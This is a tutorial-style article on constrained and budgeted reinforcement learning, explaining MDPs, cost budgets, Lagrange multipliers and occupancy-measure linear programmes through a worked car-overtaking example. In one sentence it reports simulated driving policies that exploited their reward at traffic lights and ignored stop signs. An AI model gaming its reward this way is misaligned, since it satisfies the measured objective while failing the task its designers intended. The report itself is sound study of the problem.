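# Constrained and budgeted reinforcement learning: maximising return while keeping expected cost under a budget

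## Markov decision processes, rewards and costs

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions that achieve some gain while limiting some harm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, and limits the total cost the agent may incur on average. Budgeted reinforcement learning makes that limit an input, so an operator can adjust how cautious a trained agent is while it runs. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, tested the budgeted method on a simulated spoken dialogue system, where the harm was users hanging up, and on simulated driving, where the agent had to balance speed and safety.

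Constrained and budgeted reinforcement learning both build on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty that originated in operations research in the 1950s. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward at each step.

### States, actions and policies

An MDP divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's best-known textbook.

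For a car stuck behind a lorry on a road with one lane in each direction, the state might hold the speeds of the car and the lorry, the distance between them, and the distance and speed of the next oncoming vehicle. The designer decides what counts as an action. Sutton and Barto use driving as an exercise on this choice, since the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, or choices of where to drive. Carrara and colleagues choose a middle level, giving their simulated car five manoeuvres (do nothing, go to the left lane, go to the right lane, speed up, slow down) that simpler, lower-level controllers carry out.

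The same action in the same state can lead to different results, because the oncoming driver may or may not brake. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In an MDP, this chance depends only on the present state and action, a condition called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on how the state is defined rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Bista (2026), in the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that sees only its current camera image. The robot can receive identical images while moving at different velocities, and the same action then has different consequences. Similarly, a single photograph of an approaching van would not be an adequate state for the car behind the lorry,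 because it would not show the van's speed.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). A policy is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1, as in "pull out when the gap is long enough, otherwise follow". Bista notes that in an ordinary discounted MDP, under standard assumptions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Under a budget, every optimal policy may have to choose some actions at random, which is one reason to define policies with probabilities from the start.

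### Return and discounting

The agent's aim is the total reward over a run, rather than the next reward alone. A driver who drops back from the lorry loses a little ground, sees further up the road, and may get past sooner. The return puts this into a formula. It is the discounted sum of the rewards over a run:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so dropping back from the lorry would never be worthwhile.

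Discounting also keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end, such as running a chemical plant. Without it, any reasonably good policy could accumulate infinite reward, so total reward could not be used to compare such policies. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum is finite. For example, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. In a task that ends, such as a single car trip, γ can be 1.

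### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy π. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. V(s) is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by the probability π(a | s) that the policy chooses each one.

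Q lets the car compare "pull out now" with "stay behind" at the same point on the road. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can act well by picking the action with the highest value. It needs no model of how other drivers behave, because the Q-values already account for their behaviour.

The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, links the value of one step to the value of the next:

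Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In this equation, r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under the policy, and Σ sums over all possible next states. The value of an action is therefore its expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

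*Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the equation with a grid of 25 squares. An agent moves north, south, east or west with equal probability. Two special squares give rewards of 10 and 5, bumping into the edge gives −1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The four neighbours of the centre square have values of 2.3 (north), 0.4 (east), −0.4 (south) and 0.7 (west). Going north from the centre is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07, and going east, south and west is worth 0.36, −0.36 and 0.63. The average of the four is 0.675, which agrees with the rounded value of 0.7 printed for the centre square. Since no move from the centre gives an immediate reward, the square's value comes entirely from later rewards.

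The same equation holds for the best possible policy, with V(s′) equal to the largest Q available in s′. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, places this version at the core of the field's algorithms, which differ mainly in how they approximate it. Q-learning, for example, moves its estimate of Q slightly towards the right-hand side of the equation after each observed step, so the agent can learn before the run ends and without knowing the transition probabilities.

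### The objective is an average over runs

The standard objective is the expected return from the start of a run, written J_r, where r stands for reward. "Expected" means averaged over everything left to chance: the starting situation, the behaviour of other drivers, and any random choices the policy makes. One could estimate J_r by running the same policy on many trips and averaging the returns.

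An average does not show how widely outcomes vary. Suppose one policy saves 4 minutes on every trip, while another saves 10 minutes on half of all trips and loses 2 minutes on the other half. Both have J_r = 4, so an agent trained to maximise J_r has no reason to prefer either, although a passenger with a train to catch would. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that policies with the same mean reward can differ greatly in how often they produce an excellent result. They can also differ in how often they produce a very bad one. When the reward for a run can only be 0 or 1, the mean is the success rate and fixes the whole distribution, but rewards in driving are not limited to two values. Carrara and colleagues start from the problem that maximising an expectation gives no control over the spread of performance.

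### Cost as a second signal

An MDP's reward can include penalties for harm. For example, Sutton and Barto suggest that a robot collecting empty cans might receive +1 for each can and a negative reward when it bumps into things. This approach relies on what they call the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of a single number can express any goal or purpose. They defend the hypothesis mainly by pointing to its wide use. Bista's reward for a fleet of drones that provide wireless coverage is a service score minus weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and rule violations. He warns that if the safety penalties are too weak, the learned policy may violate the constraints.

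Constrained reinforcement learning records harm as a cost, separate from the reward. In a robot navigation example from *ActSafe* (2024), a paper on safe exploration, the reward is the negative distance to the destination, and each collision with an obstacle adds 1 to the cost. Reward and cost are totalled separately, so the robot cannot offset a collision by arriving early.

Costs are defined in the same way as rewards. Each step has a cost c(s, a), and J_c is the expected discounted sum of these costs over a run. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the symbols J_r and J_c. Cost also has its own Q-function, which obeys the Bellman equation above with c in place of r. At a given point on the road, the car can therefore have two values for the action "pull out now", the expected time saved and the expected number of collisions caused.

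The budget, β, is the upper limit on J_c. A policy is feasible when J_c ≤ β, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest J_r. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, identifies this limit as what distinguishes a constrained MDP from a standard one, where the agent only maximises the reward. Other authors write the budget as d or B.

Discounting the cost gives later harms less weight. If the car makes one decision per second and γ is 0.99, a collision five minutes into the trip counts about 5% as much as one at the start, even though it is just as harmful. A designer who wants J_c to mean "expected number of collisions" therefore has to leave the cost undiscounted. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost. The same paper cautions that a policy can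 meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, since J_c, like J_r, is an average over runs.

### The running example

We can now add numbers to the example of the car behind the lorry. The example broadly follows the driving task of Carrara and colleagues, in which the agent drives on a two-lane road with slow vehicles ahead and oncoming traffic. We use collisions as the cost, rather than time spent on the wrong side of the road as they do, because collisions are easier to picture.

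The car has four policies, which differ in how long a gap in oncoming traffic it needs before pulling out. All the figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Policy | Expected cost J_c (collisions per 100,000 trips) | Expected reward J_r (minutes saved per trip) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the lorry | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake only in long gaps | 1 | 4 |
| Overtake in medium gaps | 2 | 4.5 |
| Overtake in any gap | 4 | 6 |

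The cost signal is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, and the table shows its expected total multiplied by 100,000 to avoid strings of zeros. Each trip ends, so γ is 1 for both signals. The zero in the first row is a simplification, since drivers who never overtake also have accidents.

Over 100,000 trips, overtaking only in long gaps saves about 6,700 hours of driving and leads to one collision on average. Overtaking in any gap saves 10,000 hours and leads to four. The time saved per additional expected collision varies, from 4 minutes per trip for the first to half a minute for the second and three quarters of a minute for each of the last two.

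An agent that maximises J_r alone overtakes in any gap, because that policy has the highest return in the table, 6, and the agent ignores cost. A budget of β = 1 rules out the policies in the last two rows. Following the lorry and overtaking in long gaps are both feasible, and overtaking in long gaps saves more time. If the budget falls to 0.5, only following the lorry meets it.

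## What maximising expected return leaves out in driving

The car behind the lorry overtook in any gap because its reward depended only on the minutes saved. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for each collision and still maximise a single expected return. Whether constrained reinforcement learning is worth the added complexity depends on how well that fix works.

A useful car can't avoid all risk of a crash, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Leurent's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving*, gives the example of overtaking. The driver in front may change lane at the last moment, so the only way to rule out a collision is to stay behind. Applying the same reasoning to every manoeuvre would mean never driving at all. Planners that guard against everything other drivers might do tend to get stuck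 at junctions and motorway merges, a failure known as the freezing robot problem.

### Equal averages, different worst runs

Leurent illustrates the problem with the example of a car waiting to enter a roundabout. If the car merges, it succeeds with probability 1 − δ and receives a reward of 1, or crashes with probability δ and receives −(1 − δ)/δ. If it waits, it receives 0. When δ is 1 in 100, merging earns 1 on 99 occasions out of 100 and −99 on the other, which averages 0, the same as waiting.

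A return-maximising agent would therefore merge if there were any small bonus for getting through sooner, even though merging can return as little as −99 and waiting always returns 0. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is (1 − δ)/δ for merging, which is 99 here, and 0 for waiting.

Some methods subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return, and others use only the worst runs. Both change the objective. A more modest approach keeps the objective and puts a budget on the expected value of a separate cost signal. With a cost of 1 per crash, merging has an expected cost of 0.01 and waiting has none, so a budget below 0.01 rules out always merging. Carrara and colleagues present the constrained problem as an answer to the lack of control over spread, but that seems to overstate what it does. The budget limits only the average cost, so crashes can still cluster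 and the reward can still vary widely from trip to trip.

### Rare collisions and large penalties

Real collisions are much rarer than 1 in 100, so the penalty for one has to be very large. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) show this for an overtaking manoeuvre in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. A run with an accident has a return of −K, where K is the penalty, and any other run has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly the car gets past. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected return by pK. When pK is tiny compared with 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can outscore a careful one. To keep the probability of an accident below p, the designer therefore needs K to be much larger than 1/p.

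The large penalty then makes the return very noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that its variance is at least

pK² − (pK + 1 − p)²

which is roughly pK² when p is small and K is at least 1/p. The reason is that variance depends on squares. Multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies its effect on the average by ten and its effect on the variance by a hundred.

The policy that overtakes only in long gaps collides on 1 trip in 100,000. Suppose the designer sets the penalty for a collision at 100,000 minutes.

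- The expected penalty is 100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 minute per trip.
- The variance is about 100,000² × 1/100,000, or 100,000, so the standard deviation is about 316 minutes.
- The standard error of an average over n trips, its typical distance from the true value, is 316/√n. Bringing it down to 0.1 minutes takes about 10 million trips.

A batch of 1,000 trips has a 99% chance of containing no collisions, which makes the estimated penalty 0. Nearly all the remaining batches contain one collision, which makes the estimate 100 minutes per trip. Almost no batch gives an estimate near the true value of 1 minute. The long-gap and medium-gap policies' scores under this penalty differ by half a minute, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take nearly 5 million trips with each policy.

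Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues focus mainly on policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step in the direction that sampled runs suggest will raise the return. Each run counts in proportion to its return, so a single crash can outweigh everything else in the batch. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from each return. They argue that this only shifts the difficulty to estimating the baseline from the same noisy returns. They also point out that any learner working from sampled runs needs about 1/p runs, on average, before it encounters an accident, where p is the probability of an accident in a run.

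Over the past decade, simulators have become fast enough to make ten million trips practical. GigaFlow, a driving system trained by self-play (copies of a policy sharing the road with one another), covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). At 10 km a trip, that is 160 million trips. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that large-scale training with an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm brought crash rates well below those of earlier work. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have in mind an accident probability of one in a billion, for which the same arithmetic gives 100 billion trips.

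Collision rates measured in simulation also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested self-play policies in two kinds of traffic. Policies trained with a simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions among cars driven by similar policies. Among cars following a standard hand-written model of how drivers keep their distance, the collision rate was at least about ten times higher, and it did not steadily improve with further training. A very large sample of simulated trips can therefore give a precise estimate of the collision rate that is still wrong for a different road.

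Collisions are still too rare to sample easily when they have a separate cost signal. Counting a collision as 1 instead of 100,000 shrinks the average and the standard deviation by the same factor, so an estimate of J_c accurate to 10% still needs about 10 million trips, enough to see 100 collisions. The separate signal does make the reward easier to estimate. If the accident-free returns lie between −1 and 1, a hundred trips are enough to estimate their average to within a standard error of 0.1, whereas in a combined score the noise from crashes would hide that average.

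Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't propose a separate cost either. Instead, they leave safety to a planner that involves no learning. A learned policy chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The planner then looks for a short path that fits these desires, and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. They only demonstrated this, using proprietary software, on a double merge, where cars from two sides have to cross each other's paths. The protection depends on how the planner predicts other drivers' movements. If it allows for every possible movement, the car stays in the garage, as in Leurent's example. If it allows only for likely ones, some risk remains, and someone still has to decide how much to accept.

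### One weight for two aims

Suppose now that sampling is free and every average is known exactly. The agent maximises a weighted sum

J_r − λJ_c

where λ is the price of a unit of cost in units of reward. In the running example, J_r is in minutes per trip and J_c in collisions per 100,000 trips, so λ = 1 is the charge of 100,000 minutes used above, about 69 days for each collision. The table gives each policy's score at four prices.

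| Policy | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake only in long gaps | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3 | −1 |
| Overtake in medium gaps | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| Overtake in any gap | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | −14 |

Taking only long gaps scores 4 − λ, taking any gap scores 6 − 4λ, and staying behind the lorry scores 0. Taking any gap is therefore best when λ is below 2/3, taking only long gaps is best when λ is between 2/3 and 4, and staying behind the lorry is best when λ is above 4.

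The penalty accounts for collision risk, and raising it makes the car more careful. The selected policy is also never wasteful, because any policy with a higher J_r and no higher J_c would have scored higher. So the policy that a weight selects has the highest J_r of any policy within a budget equal to its own J_c. A designer who happens to choose λ = 1 gets exactly the policy that a budget of β = 1 would have given.

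A suitable weight λ is hard to choose in advance. Raising λ from 0.66 to 0.67 cuts collisions from 4 to 1 per 100,000 trips, but raising it further to 3.9 changes nothing. Neither effect can be predicted from the weight alone, because both depend on how many minutes and collisions each policy produces, which training is supposed to discover. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that suitable weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

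The values of λ at which the best policy changes also depend on the road. If heavier traffic halves the time each policy saves but leaves its collisions unchanged, the two values fall to 1/3 and 2. A car trained with λ = 0.5 then overtakes only in long gaps instead of in any gap, and one trained with λ = 3 stops overtaking. With a budget of β = 1, the best policy on both roads is to overtake only in long gaps.

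In a presentation of their work, Carrara and colleagues say that a fixed reward function guarantees only that the optimal policy lies somewhere on the curve of best trade-offs between expected speed and expected crashes. The weight determines where, but the designer finds out only after training. On a plot of expected speed against expected crashes, all policies with the same total score for given weights lie on a straight line. Carrara and colleagues go further elsewhere and argue that the car company cannot control where on the best-scoring line its optimal policy falls. Read literally, this is too strong, because that line often meets the set of achievable policies at a single point, as it does at λ = 1 in the table, and the weight then determines the policy completely.

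### The policy that no weight selects

Overtaking in medium gaps needs λ below 0.5 to beat overtaking in long gaps, and λ above 0.75 to beat overtaking in any gap, so no value of λ gives it the highest expected return. Yet none of the other three policies saves more time with as few collisions, and it is the best of the four for a designer who can accept 2 collisions per 100,000 trips.

A graph with J_c on the horizontal axis and J_r on the vertical axis shows why. Medium gaps, at (2, 4.5), lie below the straight line from long gaps, at (1, 4), to any gap, at (4, 6), because that line has a height of about 4.67 at a cost of 2. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to lowering a ruler with slope λ onto the points from above. Whatever its slope, the ruler touches long gaps or any gap before it can reach medium gaps.

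The car could instead decide at random before each trip, overtaking only in long gaps with probability 2/3 and in any gap with probability 1/3. Its expected cost would be 2 collisions per 100,000 trips and its expected saving 4.67 minutes, which beats medium gaps. With such mixtures allowed, the reward-cost frontier, the best expected reward attainable at each level of expected cost, runs along the straight line between the two policies, and medium gaps fall below it. If mixtures are acceptable, the weighted sum loses nothing by excluding medium gaps. If the designer wants the car to behave the same way on every trip, excluding them is a real loss.

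Even when mixtures are allowed, no weight makes the agent prefer the mixture. At λ = 2/3, long gaps, any gap and every mixture of the two all score 3.33, so the agent has no reason to choose the mixture that meets a budget of 2. The literal argument about the line does hold here. At any other λ, one of the two original policies scores higher than the mixture. Leurent gives a smaller example, with a safe action that brings no reward and no cost and a risky one that brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. With a budget of 1/2, the best policy takes each action half the time and has an expected return of 5. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action. If it is above 10, the agent never does, and at exactly 10 every policy scores the same.

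Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a task that a robot can fail while maximising expected return, whatever fixed reward each place is given. The robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability achieves this exactly. But if the two regions have different rewards, a robot maximising return has no reason to visit the one with the lower reward. If the regions have the same reward and it is higher than the base's, the robot can stay in one region forever. If they have the same reward and it is lower than the base's, the robot returns to base at every other step, so it spends only half its time in the regions instead of the required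 two thirds. If all three rewards are equal, every behaviour earns the same return, including those that fail the task.

### Tuning the weight by trial

A designer can still choose λ by trial and error, trying λ = 0.5, counting 4 collisions, then trying λ = 1, counting 1, and stopping there. This works well with four policies and known averages, but in practice every trial requires a new training run, followed by enough driving to measure a rare event.

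Leurent tested three agents at a simulated intersection. The agent that earned the highest total reward used a neural network that picks out which nearby vehicles to attend to. It also collided more often than a more timid agent that waited for the intersection to clear, and Leurent says its more aggressive behaviour might not be desirable in practice. He could have raised the collision penalty, but too high a penalty makes the car overcautious, and each change to the reward requires retraining the policy from scratch.

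Tuning λ by trial and error can also produce a trade-off between time and collisions that nobody would defend if it were written out. One way to check is to calculate the collision rate at which a reward function gives driving and not driving the same expected return. At λ = 0.5, a policy that saves 6 minutes per trip scores higher than following the lorry as long as it has fewer than 12 collisions per 100,000 trips. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this kind of calculation for nine published reward functions. For all nine, the break-even collision rate was at least as high as that of drunk teenage drivers in the United States.

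The learning process may help explain such low penalties. Suppose a half-trained car still collides on 1 trip in 1,000. At λ = 1, the collision penalty averages 100 minutes per trip, far more than the car can save by overtaking, so it learns to stay behind the lorry. To get it to overtake, the designer has to cut λ below 0.06. If λ stays there as the car improves, the finished car overtakes in any gap. Knox and colleagues observe that the effective weight on collisions has to rise as driving improves. They also warn that adjusting a reward until the agent looks good has consequences that usually go unexamined.

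A hand-set collision penalty is also difficult to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other rewards and penalties (*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A penalty of 100 may be severe in one design and trivial in another.

Two developments weaken the complaint about retraining. First, algorithms can adjust λ automatically during training until the cost meets a target, but that target is a budget, so the designer is already solving the constrained problem. Second, the policy can take the reward weights as an input. GigaFlow trains one policy over a range of weights, so an operator can change its driving style without retraining it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on the map of a real city and confirmed that changing the weights varied the behaviour as intended.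 They also found that policies exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Changing the weights can't correct for something the reward doesn't measure, and a budget on a badly chosen cost would fail for the same reason.

Maximising a single expected return, with collisions included as a weighted term, is the natural objective for a designer who knows what a collision is worth in minutes or money. Knox and colleagues propose designing driving rewards in a currency for this reason. But a designer may know only that 1 collision per 100,000 trips is tolerable and 4 are not. They would then have to find acceptable weights by experiment, and repeat the experiment when the traffic changes, whereas a budget lets them set the limit of 1 per 100,000 directly.

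## The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost signal and a budget that the designer fixes before training. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ β

over all policies π, including policies that act at random and policies that remember everything that has happened in the run. Larger problems have several costs, each with its own budget. The constraint need not concern collisions or any other physical harm. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the ordinary return while requiring that the return stay above a floor when an adversary tampers with the agent's inputs.

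CMDPs, like MDPs, come from operations research. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues list highway management among their applications, citing work from 1982. In 1985 Beutler and Ross studied controlled Markov chains with a limit on long-run average cost, and showed that an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), reduces the problem to a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are straight-line functions of the unknowns.

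### Occupancy measures

Policies are awkward to search over directly because J_r and J_c are nonlinear functions of the policy. The probability of a run involves a product of action probabilities, one for each step. The reduction to a linear programme replaces these action probabilities with new unknowns, which measure how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s:

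x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t

Many authors multiply this by 1 − γ, so that the entries add up to 1 and can be read as frequencies. The version without that factor also works for trips that end, where γ can be 1.

Each visit to a state-action pair brings the reward r(s, a) and the cost c(s, a), so the totals are

J_r = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and J_c = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

Both are straight-line functions of x. Doubling the time spent on an action doubles its contribution to each.

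Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, because an agent can't be in a state more often than it starts or arrives there. For every state s′, the entries must satisfy

Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′. The left side adds up the visits to s′ over all actions. The right side adds the starts in s′ to the discounted arrivals from every state-action pair.

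For example, a car behind the lorry might pull out with probability 1/4 each second and otherwise wait. If the run ends when it pulls out and γ is 1, the car makes four decisions on average, three to wait and one to pull out. The equation balances because four visits equal one start plus three arrivals from waiting. Dividing the one pull-out by the four visits also recovers the policy's probability of 1/4.

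The same division works in every state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / (total visits to s)

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses it to show that the agent does not need to remember the past. Any policy, even one that uses the full history, has an occupancy measure, and dividing as above gives a policy that depends only on the current state. With that policy fixed, the balance equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so the new policy has the same occupancy measure as the old one, and therefore the same J_r and J_c. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and one discount factor for reward and cost.

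The last assumption may not hold, since a designer may want to discount minutes saved but count every collision nearly in full. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers objectives and constraints with different discount factors. It shows that if any policy is feasible, there is an optimal policy that can randomise and vary with time up to a certain step, then follows one fixed deterministic rule.

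Undiscounted totals, such as the car's, need care because the sums might be infinite. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints*, show that under technical conditions policies that depend only on the current state still suffice, and that the linear programme still has the same optimal value as the constrained problem.

### The linear programme

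The whole problem can now be written in terms of x:

- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ β
- with the balance equation holding for every state, and every x(s, a) at least 0.

Standard software solves these linear programmes in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. But each programme requires the transition probabilities and has one unknown for every state-action pair. A self-driving car whose state includes exact speeds and distances has far too many pairs, and nobody knows the probabilities of what other drivers will do next. The linear programme is therefore mostly useful for showing what the solution looks like, and learning algorithms have to find that solution by other means.

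The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Let the car choose one of its four policies at the start of each trip, as if that choice were a single action. The unknowns are then the shares of trips on which it follows the lorry (x₁), takes only long gaps (x₂), takes medium gaps (x₃) and takes any gap (x₄). With a budget of β = 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, the programme is to maximise

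4x₂ + 4.5x₃ + 6x₄

subject to x₂ + 2x₃ + 4x₄ ≤ 2, with the four shares adding up to 1.

The solution is x₂ = 2/3 and x₄ = 1/3. This is the same mixture of long gaps and any gap that beat medium gaps earlier, 4.67 minutes to 4.5.

We can use a Lagrange multiplier to prove that no policy within the budget does better than the mixture. With a penalty of λ = 2/3 per unit of cost, the long-gaps and any-gap policies tie for the best score, 3.33, and no mixture scores higher. A policy within the budget incurs a penalty of at most 2/3 × 2 = 1.33, so its saving before the penalty is at most 3.33 + 1.33 = 4.67, which the mixture attains.

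Other values of λ give valid but looser upper bounds, such as 5 minutes at λ = 1 and 6 minutes at λ = 0. The lowest upper bound over all λ equals the best attainable reward, a property called strong duality. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues attribute this theorem for constrained reinforcement learning to Paternain and others, and stress that it holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy. It holds because the problem is a linear programme when written in terms of the occupancy measure x.

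### The multiplier as a price

At the solution, λ is the slope of the reward-cost frontier. Going from accepting only long gaps to accepting any gap saves two minutes per trip and adds three collisions per 100,000 trips, so the slope is 2/3 of a minute per trip for each additional collision per 100,000 trips. Over 100,000 trips, that is about 66,667 minutes, or 46 days, saved per additional collision.

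The designer doesn't have to specify the trade-off between return and cost, because the budget and the road determine it. The table shows the best policy for each of several budgets.

| Budget β | Best policy | J_r (minutes per trip) | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follow the lorry | 0 | 4 or more |
| 0.5 | Follow the lorry on half of trips, long gaps on half | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | Long gaps | 4 | 2/3 to 4 |
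| 2 | Long gaps on two thirds of trips, any gap on one third | 4.67 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Long gaps on one third of trips, any gap on two thirds | 5.33 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Any gap | 6 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 6 | Any gap | 6 | 0 |

Below β = 1 the multiplier is 4, or 400,000 minutes per collision, because the first collision the budget allows saves much more time than later ones. The frontier has a corner at β = 1. Tightening the budget slightly would lose time at a rate of 4, while loosening it would save time at a rate of only 2/3, so any multiplier between 2/3 and 4 is valid there. A designer can therefore use the multiplier to check a budget after solving the problem. A designer who set β = 0.5 and then learned that it implied 400,000 minutes per collision might decide that the budget was too tight, or might be content with it.

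### Why the best policy may randomise

On the graph of J_r against J_c, mixtures fill the space between the deterministic policies, so the achievable points form a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. The best feasible policy is the highest point of the polygon at or to the left of β. This point is either a corner or on an edge between two corners, so with one constraint, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies.

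Counting the non-zero unknowns in the linear programme shows how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. A linear programme that has a solution always has one with at most as many non-zero unknowns as constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. Here the constraints are one balance equation per state, plus the budget. Each state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero unknown, which leaves one extra. So there is an optimal policy that is deterministic except in at most one state, where it chooses at random between two actions. Szepesvári, citing Altman's book, notes that with n budgets the agent needs to randomise in at most n states.

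An agent that randomises in one state would make a new random choice every time it returned there. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies that avoid this, and the number of constraints limits how much they randomise over any run. The car's mixture also avoids it, since it needs only one random choice before each trip.

Engineers may still refuse to let a car choose its level of risk at random. Szepesvári gives autonomous driving as an example where randomisation raises problems of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Seeded random numbers make the choice reproducible, but they don't make it easier to explain to someone hit on a trip when the car was taking any gap. In the running example, insisting on a single policy loses 10 seconds per trip at β = 2. At β = 0.5 it loses the full 2 minutes, because the only single policy within the budget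 is to follow the lorry.

Insisting on a deterministic policy also makes the problem much harder to compute. Szepesvári presents a proof, due to Feinberg, that merely checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the number of states grows. The proof uses the old problem of finding a round trip through a network of towns that visits each town once:

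1. Each town becomes a state and each road an action.
2. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting town.
3. With N towns, a deterministic policy has a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it returns to the start every N steps, which means that it has found such a round trip.
4. Two constraints, one setting a minimum return and the other a maximum, can demand exactly that value.

A method that could always check feasibility quickly would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) nevertheless argue that safety-critical robots need policies that are deterministic and optimal from every state. They warn that requiring both can make learning unstable.

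### Feasible budgets and Slater's condition

A budget can be too small for any policy to meet. With one cost, we can check this by solving an ordinary MDP for the policy with the lowest J_c and comparing its cost with β. In the running example, every budget from 0 upwards is feasible only because a car following the lorry never crashes. If such a car had 0.3 collisions per 100,000 trips, no policy would meet a budget of 0.2. With several budgets and a common discount factor, the problem is still a linear programme, but checking feasibility becomes NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors, according to a theorem of Feinberg's that Szepesvári cites.

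Many theorems about CMDPs assume Slater's condition, which is slightly stronger than feasibility because it requires some policy with J_c strictly below β. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume it for their main result, where some policy must satisfy every constraint with a margin.

The margin limits how large the multiplier λ can get. The frontier flattens as the budget grows, so λ at β can't exceed the average slope between a lower-cost policy and the optimum. Following the lorry has cost 0 and saves 0 minutes, and the optimum at β = 2 saves 4.67, so λ is at most 4.67/2, or 2.33. Its true value is 2/3. The limit loosens as the margin shrinks, and disappears when there is no margin.

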